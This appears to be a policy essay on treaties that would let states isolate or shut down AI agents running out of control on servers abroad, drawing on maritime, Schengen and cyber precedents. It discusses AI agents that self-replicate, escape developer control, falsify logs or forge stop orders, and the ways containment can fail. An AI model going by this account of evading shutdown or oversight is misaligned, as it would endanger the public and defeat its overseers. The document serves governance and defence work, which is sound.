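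The Budapest Convention contains one example of advance consent to remote action. Under Article 32, police in one member state may use a computer in their own country to access data stored in another member state, without asking that state's government, if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. If the customer who rented the Frankfurt servers had that authority and cooperated, the Canadian police could read what was on them without first asking the German government.

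Article 32 gives standing authorization only to obtain data. It doesn't let the Canadians delete the agent, change its instructions or disconnect the server. Russia has long objected to even this limited permission as an infringement of sovereignty, and it never joined the convention.

The UN convention gives the host state more protection. Under Article 5, it does not entitle a state to perform functions in another state's territory that the other's law reserves for its own authorities, so a foreign government could hardly rely on it to shut down a server there.

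A closer parallel is the US military's "hunt forward" operations, in which Cyber Command sends teams abroad to look for intruders on partners' networks. The partner invites the team, decides which networks it may examine, and normally removes whatever the team finds. A government that already trusts these teams might let them help with a dangerous AI system. But the invitations cover planned visits, so nobody has to decide during an emergency whether to admit a foreign team.

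No public agreement appears to give a state advance consent to isolate or stop an AI system on computers in another state's territory. Governments, particularly close military allies, could have made such arrangements in secret, since they rarely publish the terms of their cooperation on cyber operations. But a secret arrangement would not help governments outside it, and the people whose computers it affected could not find out what it allowed.

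### What experts and officials have proposed

Much of the discussion since September has been about when one government should warn another. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

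The choice of test would matter in practice. On a literal reading, the Hugging Face attack meets Triolo's test, since agents broke into an American platform, but it is less clear that it meets Chan's. It is hard to imagine Washington hurrying to tell Beijing about an American company's agents attacking another American company, unless the agents seemed likely to spread. Neither test would require reporting the breach of the Australian portal through the channel, because Australia isn't part of it.

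Triolo thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold and some technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. None of these suggestions requires either state to let foreign officials into its networks.

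Older proposals also leave the action to each state. In September 2024, scientists from China and several Western countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called for emergency preparedness agreements. Under these agreements, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents and prepare contingency plans together. In an emergency, each authority would presumably deal with the computers in its own country.

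Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that goes much further. It would let member states take necessary and proportionate "protective actions" against anyone building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, including in countries that had not joined. Between members, this would work somewhat like standing authorization. Against a country that had not joined, such actions could not rest on consent, and the draft justifies them as self-defence instead. The treaty is also designed for a government or company that refuses to stop, whereas in the Frankfurt example Germany wants the agent gone as much as Canada does.

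Bessent has raised the subject more cautiously, saying that future talks with China could cover protocols for responding to autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such a protocol might settle only who calls whom and what each government then does at home. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries' relationship can bear for now.

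## Which treaty features could carry over to AI emergencies

Governments that wanted to agree in advance on stopping dangerous AI systems in each other's territory would have no AI treaty to copy, so they would have to borrow from agreements on drugs, weapons, fishing, robbery and oil. These agreements differ from one another on almost every important point.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Time limit | If nobody answers | Powers | Flag or host state's right to stop it | Who pays for damage | Recorded use |
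|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Guyana drug agreement | Suspected trafficking | None | Officers may go ahead | Search and detain at sea; board and secure in Guyanese waters | Can send instructions at any time | Governments consult | Regular for US drug agreements as a group |
| US–Mongolia weapons agreement | Suspected weapons shipment | Two hours from receipt | Consent | Search, then detain if there is evidence | Can refuse before the deadline | Boarding state, under its own law | None public |
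| SUA Protocol, four-hour option | Suspected listed offence | Four hours from acknowledgement | Consent | Search and question | Can refuse before the deadline | Boarding state, even for a reasonable mistake | None public |
| Fish Stocks Agreement | None needed to inspect | Three working days after notice of a serious violation | Inspectors may take the boat to port | Inspect, secure evidence | Can take over the case | Inspecting state, if it acted unlawfully or excessively | 134 inspections in one Pacific scheme in 2025 |
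| Schengen pursuit | Suspect caught in the act, or escaped prisoner | Set by the host, if any | Officers may continue | Follow; detain if the host allows it | At once, without reasons | Host pays, acting state reimburses | No public total |
| Schengen urgent surveillance | Suspected listed offence | Five hours from crossing | Officers must stop | Watch | At once, without reasons | Host pays, acting state reimburses | No public total |
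| Intervention Convention | Grave and imminent pollution danger after an accident | None | Coastal state may act | Any necessary and proportionate measure | None | Coastal state, for excessive measures | Hard to find |
| Prüm Article 25 | Imminent danger to people | Until the host takes over | Officers may continue | Provisional measures | Can give binding instructions | Host pays, acting state reimburses | Hard to find |

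Only the agreements on drug patrols and fisheries inspections have good evidence of regular use, and both activities are routine. The agreements for rare emergencies have almost no public record of use. An AI emergency would also be rare, so a rule that works for frequent drug patrols might still fail the first time anyone needs it for a data centre.

Several authors have compared the sea with computer networks. *Like the Sea So Cyberspace* argues that the history of maritime law can guide rules for cyberspace, and *Innocent Packets?* proposes applying the law of the sea's navigation rules there. But those rules mostly cover who may pass, not who may stop something, which is the issue in an AI emergency. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Law of the sea* is more relevant because it considers whether a navy could exercise the right of visit by cyber means, which it calls "unclear and disputed". No published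 work seems to compare the boarding and pursuit treaties with AI emergencies, and no government appears to have applied their rules to an AI system, so any claim about how they would work there is an inference.

### A contact point that must acknowledge

For AI, each government would name an office that answers at any hour, where someone would have to acknowledge an alert within, say, fifteen minutes. That person would need to be able to reach an engineer and have the power to order a data centre to disconnect a server. It would also be useful to adopt a rule from the weapons agreement with the Marshall Islands. In the U.S. Department of State's text, the side that made the request must also acknowledge the answer in writing, so both governments know which messages arrived.

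A designated contact point is the easiest feature to recommend, because it helps even if foreign officials never act themselves. If the host state takes the call and cuts off the AI agent itself, it doesn't need to consent to foreign enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends setting up AI hotlines and sharing the locations of large data centres, which would help whoever takes the call find the right building.

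An emergency call to another country achieves little if the person who answers has no legal power to act. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares national rules on halting AI systems and finds large differences. Vietnam's AI law lets a state agency require the suspension of a system after a serious incident, while Korea's framework act at most implies that a system must have a shutdown capability. Vietnam's law puts its duties on developers and providers. A data centre that only rents out servers may be neither, so the agency's order might not apply to the company that can shut the system down.

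The other weakness is lack of practice. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the 2026 agent incidents, describes Israeli and Jordanian responders who simulated an earthquake together and developed a joint operating procedure for it. The SUA Protocol encourages its members to write such procedures for boardings, and the Marshall Islands agreement requires the two governments to evaluate at least once a year how it is working. An AI agreement should probably also require an unannounced annual drill, held at night.

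### A closed list of triggers

A government is unlikely to consent in advance to foreign action against "dangerous AI" if someone else decides what that means. It would want a short list of events that permit such action, and the list would have to allow action before the damage is complete.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of this kind for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three events count as urgent even if nobody has confirmed any harm: an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); or the developer loses control. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox. California's AI law, by contrast, counts stolen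 weights as a critical incident only after death, injury or property damage.

The list of AI emergencies that permit foreign action should be narrower than the list of those that call for international coordination. According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, and their framework escalates the case. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) presents it as a case study of what happens without international coordination. But xAI could change or switch off its own chatbot, so stopping the images did not require permission to enter a foreign data centre.

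A workable trigger for foreign action might be that an AI system is running outside its developer's control, it is causing or about to cause serious harm, and the host state can't stop it in time. Prüm's emergency rule already contains versions of the second and third conditions.

Any closed list goes out of date. The right of visit still covers pirate radio but not drug smuggling, decades after that stopped making sense. Governments could review an AI list at the yearly evaluation, but each would have to agree to any addition, and a new kind of incident could easily occur first. I think a narrow list is still worth having, because the likely alternative is no advance consent at all.

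### Consent after a fixed time

A two-hour deadline suits a freighter but may be far too long for software. If an agent's model takes up one terabyte and a server can send it at 10 gigabits a second, one copy takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. If every copy immediately starts copying itself, one agent becomes 512 in two hours and more than 260,000 in four. A real agent would probably run out of servers to rent long before that, but a deadline measured in hours could still come too late.

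If silence means consent after a deadline as short as ten minutes, a government can lose its right to decide because an official is briefly away. In a cyber emergency, the agents may also have disrupted the host's telephones or email, so that nobody can answer. The rule would then treat the victim's silence as agreement. The host might badly need help but be unable to check what the helpers were doing.

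The Schengen rule on urgent surveillance is better than a rule that treats the host's silence as consent, because the permission expires if the host doesn't reply. In an AI emergency, acting before the host replies would be acceptable only if the first steps did little damage, since the host might not hear about them until afterwards. Among close partners, the best use of a time limit is probably a short permission to isolate a server. Treating silence as consent to anything more drastic looks like a mistake.

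### Powers in steps

A boarding team may have permission to search a ship but not to detain it. An AI agreement could divide the work in a similar way:

1. Confirm what is running on the server, and save the logs.
2. Cut the server's connection to the outside world, but leave it switched on.
3. Switch it off.
4. Delete the AI system.

The first two steps are largely reversible. If the engineers disconnect the wrong machine, they can reconnect it, and leaving a server on preserves evidence in its memory that switching it off would destroy. The last two steps should require the host's express authorization. *The Crowd in the Machine* also calls for a preserved record of evidence, with defined terms for independent access, which would be hard to provide if the first responders deleted everything.

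Isolating a server can fail if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere. It can also cause harm that reconnecting the server doesn't undo, for example if a hospital was using the same machine. Both are reasons to choose the target carefully, but deletion has the same problems and adds others, so isolating first still seems right.

The agreement would also have to give the engineers legal authority for each step. If Denmark treated such consent as it treats consent to a boarding under the SUA Protocol, a foreign engineer who entered a Danish server with the government's permission might still break Danish computer crime law. The owners of the data on the server could also object, much as the Winner's crew did.

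### A host officer in the response team

The equivalent of a shiprider would be a host-state officer who sits in the acting state's cyber centre and can order a data centre in the host state to disconnect a server. The decision would take minutes and would be the host's own, made under its own law. This would avoid most of the Danish problem, provided the host's law lets the officer give the order.

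States are still signing such agreements for ships. In May 2026 the United States and Liberia signed one that lets officials of each country sail on the other's vessels, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*. The agreement covers illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy.

Staffing would limit the idea. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. A cyber centre with officers from twenty countries would therefore need about a hundred of them, and most would be idle on most nights. They would also see the acting state's secret tools and intelligence. For these reasons, the arrangement makes sense for close allies that host a lot of computing power. It could work by secure video link if neither side wants foreign officers in the room.

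Foreign specialists could instead join a team run by the host. When a ship is in one state's territory or waters, the Marshall Islands agreement lets that state ask the other to send officials with specialized skills to help search it. An AI version would let the host borrow engineers while still making every decision. Governments should find this easier to accept than a foreign team acting alone.

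### A private company that answers for the state

Liberia lets a private registry company give or refuse consent to foreign boardings of Liberian ships suspected of carrying weapons. For AI, the natural candidate for this role is the company that operates the data centre. It knows which customer rents which machine, has staff on duty at night, and can cut a machine's connection without damaging anything else in the building.

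The conflict of interest would be worse than Liberia's, because a data centre company wants to keep its customers, and the customer might be the developer that lost control of the agent. The company may also answer to a foreign government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that operators are not always based in the country where the data centre stands, and describes them as "hooks" through which their home state can claim jurisdiction. If an American company could consent to an American request on Germany's behalf, the US government would have a good deal of influence over both the request and the consent.

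The company should therefore confirm the facts and carry out the disconnection, while a public official gives the state's consent. The company can still act earlier under its own contract, and in many cases that would end the emergency.

### Stopping on request

Police who chase a suspect across a Schengen border must stop as soon as the host country tells them to. The same rule for AI would make governments much less afraid to consent in advance, since they could agree to a category of cases and still end any operation they disliked. The host could also control access by issuing foreign engineers a login that it can cancel.

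Some actions can't be stopped once they start. After the French gendarmerie sent its clean-up command to a computer infected with Retadup, no foreign government could recall the command. An agreement should exclude such actions from advance consent or require the host country's approval for each one.

The two governments would also need a way to verify each other's stop orders, because agents that can falsify logs might be able to forge a message from a ministry. They would need to know who may give these orders. For AI, a single named official would be better than several agencies that might contradict each other.

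With those additions, the right to stop an operation would probably do more than any other feature to win a government's agreement, and it is only a small constraint on the acting state if the host really wants the agent gone.

### Compensation

Suppose foreign engineers isolate a server, and a dentist whose booking system runs on the same machine loses €3,000. Under the Schengen rule, the dentist would claim from her own government, which would recover the money from the acting state. Under the Barbados drug agreement, she would have to claim from the foreign agency that disconnected her. She would receive compensation under the SUA Protocol if the suspicion that prompted the isolation proved unfounded, but nothing under the oil convention if the measure was necessary.

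The Schengen rule is the best model for the procedure, but the dentist may get nothing if the host's law allows its own police to cut off a server in an emergency. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks to other fields, including nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, for ways to compensate people for cross-border AI harm. Vaccine schemes fit the dentist's case rather well, because they can pay people hurt by a measure that protects everyone else without requiring proof that anyone made a mistake.

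Governments could be discouraged from helping if they had to pay generous compensation. Interrupting a server that runs a bank's payments might cost millions in an hour, and the acting state may be trying to protect the host state as well as itself. Capping each claim would make governments less reluctant, and so would letting the acting state recover the money from the developer that lost control of its AI.

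### Different terms for different partners

A country might trust Canada to isolate a server but trust China only to telephone. Schengen lets a country make that kind of distinction by setting separate terms for each neighbour, which the SUA Protocol doesn't allow.

In an AI agreement, every member could start with the same modest duties, such as answering alerts, and then offer more to the partners it chose. This would let rivals join the same agreement and let a government begin cautiously, widening its consent after a few successful drills. The government should also be free to narrow that consent again, which Schengen does not allow.

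Schengen states set their own terms for cross-border pursuit by declaration, and the resulting variety led some governments to tell their police to give up at the border. An engineer responding to an AI emergency at night would find such declarations no easier to read, so a treaty should offer perhaps three standard packages and no custom terms. This would not help with a state that declines every package, and an AI agent might end up on servers there by accident or because somebody chose that state for having declined.

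### Two data centres at 02:00

At 02:00, state A traces AI agents that are disrupting its ambulance service to two data centres, one in state B and one in state C. Both operators refuse to disconnect a paying customer without an order from their own government. A sends requests to both governments' contact points. An official in B acknowledges the request at 02:10 and goes to find someone who can decide. Nobody in C answers the phone, but an email reaches the inbox. Both governments approve the requests at 08:00.

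Assume that A's engineers can isolate the servers remotely in ten minutes, and that B and C have accepted whichever rule applies.

| Rule | A may act in B | A may act in C |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour consent, as in the Mongolia agreement | From about 04:00 | From about 04:00, if an unread email counts as received |
| SUA four-hour option | From 06:10, to inspect only | Probably not before 08:00 |
| Schengen five-hour rule, applied to isolation | From 02:00 to 07:00 | From 02:00 to 07:00 |
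| B has an officer on duty with A's team, and C does not | As soon as the officer agrees | Not before 08:00 |

Under the two-hour rule, the ambulance service suffers for two hours before A can act. B might also argue that its acknowledgement was a response, in which case the rule would give A no consent. An agreement should therefore define a response as a yes, a no or a request for a fixed amount of extra time.

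The SUA rule works worst. The four-hour period starts at 02:10 for B and may never start for C. Even at 06:10, A would have permission only for the equivalent of a search, so its engineers could confirm that the agents were on the server but not cut them off. The protocol's exception for imminent danger to life might allow them to do so, since the danger to patients waiting for ambulances would seem to qualify. But that exception is written for teams already acting under the article, so relying on it in C would be risky.

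The five-hour rule is the fastest when no host officer is available. A isolates both servers by 02:10 and notifies both governments as it does so. However, A must stop at 07:00, an hour before anyone in B or C decides. If stopping means reconnecting the servers, the agents get an hour to continue or escape. The agreement should instead require A's engineers to leave the servers isolated, log out and hand control to the operator. The Schengen drafters did not face this problem, because police can stop watching a suspect without having to reconnect anything.

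With B's officer on duty, the servers in B could be offline within 15 minutes, on B's authority. But the agents in C keep running until 08:00 and may rent new machines in B or elsewhere, so a faster answer from one host is worth much less if another can't respond until morning.

On these facts, the five-hour rule protects A's patients best, and the officer gives B the most control. Governments may agree to the officer more readily, because few would let foreign officials interfere with computers on their soil before any of their own officials were awake. Those that did would probably insist on a short list of triggers and allow nothing beyond isolation.

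### Data centres stand on land

Boardings under the SUA Protocol and the weapons agreements take place outside every state's territorial sea, where no government is sovereign. A government gives up more when it consents to enforcement on land. Most members of the Caribbean drug agreement gave some advance consent for the high seas, but none gave it for its own waters. The Schengen, Prüm and Benelux rules, which European neighbours with long experience of cooperation made for each other, are better precedents for enforcement at a data centre.

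Acting without consent would be hard to defend in much of the world. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) reports that the African Union, which represents 55 states, considers any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on foreign territory unlawful. Most Western governments look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions before calling an operation unlawful. Disabling a server would probably meet that test because it causes a loss of functionality. Japan is in this second group, and its law now authorizes "remote access and neutralization measures" against cyber threats, but a Japanese statute can't supply another state's consent.

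Kurosaki thinks international law is moving towards the African Union's view, partly because governments have begun to treat AI infrastructure as a strategic asset. If he is right, advance consent will become more necessary, and governments may be less willing to give it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a similar difficulty with controls built into AI chips: the strongest enforcement tools attract the most severe political objections. It also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely.

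### One flag, many servers

A ship has one flag state, so a navy knows which government to ask for permission to board, whereas an AI system may run in ten countries at once, on servers whose operators come from several others. The developer's home state somewhat resembles a flag state because it can give the developer orders, but its consent wouldn't let anyone enter a data centre in another country.

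Each additional host government raises the chance of failure. If each of ten governments independently has a 90 percent chance of answering in time, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. Shared procedures would improve those odds, but separate bilateral agreements would leave gaps wherever two governments had not signed one.

The research on AI emergencies has not filled this gap. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which matches types of incident to proportionate responses, lists the lack of international coordination among its most significant limitations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that copies itself to many rented servers and causes hundreds of deaths before the international community deletes every copy. Deleting them all would require legal authority in each country involved.

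### Finding the machine and finding the culprit

A two-hour deadline for consent can make sense even though attribution may take days, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. To isolate an agent, A needs to know which server it is on, but not who built it. The Intervention Convention similarly lets a coastal state deal with a leaking tanker before anyone has decided who was at fault for the accident. An AI agreement should also let states act before blame is settled.

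Finding the server can be hard. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing a system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. But that address may belong to a relay that only passes traffic on, and a request based on the relay's address would send engineers to the wrong country. The request should therefore set out the technical evidence so that the host can check it, just as a boarding request sets out the grounds for suspicion.

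The same paper describes shutting down a system as fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres, and much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers. Vermeer examined technical ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and doubts that existing tools would be reliable. He also warns that unilateral action at short notice is risky and likely to be insufficient, and calls for coordination before a crisis. Advance consent is consistent with that advice, but it would help mainly in the early hours, while the system is still on machines that somebody can locate.

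### Harm to other users

Cutting off the wrong server may interrupt services for people with no connection to the agent, whereas boarding the wrong freighter delays one ship. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that even seconds of disruption to control networks such as those for electricity can cause outages and safety hazards.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The treaties on drugs and weapons contain little on the last condition beyond general duties to protect life and the ship, because stopping a suspect freighter seldom endangers a whole city. The Intervention Convention's proportionality test is more useful. It would require A to compare the harm from the agents with the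 harm from the shutdown, and to choose the least damaging measure that would work. A can't make that comparison without knowing what else runs on the server, which is another reason to call the operator first.

### Rivals and home states

If the acting state is a rival, the host will worry that the visiting engineers might copy the weights of a valuable model. The host might never find out, because, as Kurosaki notes, a system whose weights have been stolen continues to function normally. It is probably sensible for rivals to agree only on a contact point and a promise by each government to act at home. If they agree on anything more, the same-day exit in Mongolia's arrangements with third states would be worth copying.

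Even a friendly acting state can have a conflict of interest. If the developer that lost control of the agent is based there, the state may want to protect the company from lawsuits or itself from embarrassment, and deleting the agent would also delete much of the evidence. The maritime agreements have a mild version of this problem when they let an American agency judge damage done by American officers. For AI, the host should receive a complete copy of the logs before anyone deletes anything, and its own investigators should decide when the server can go back to its owner.
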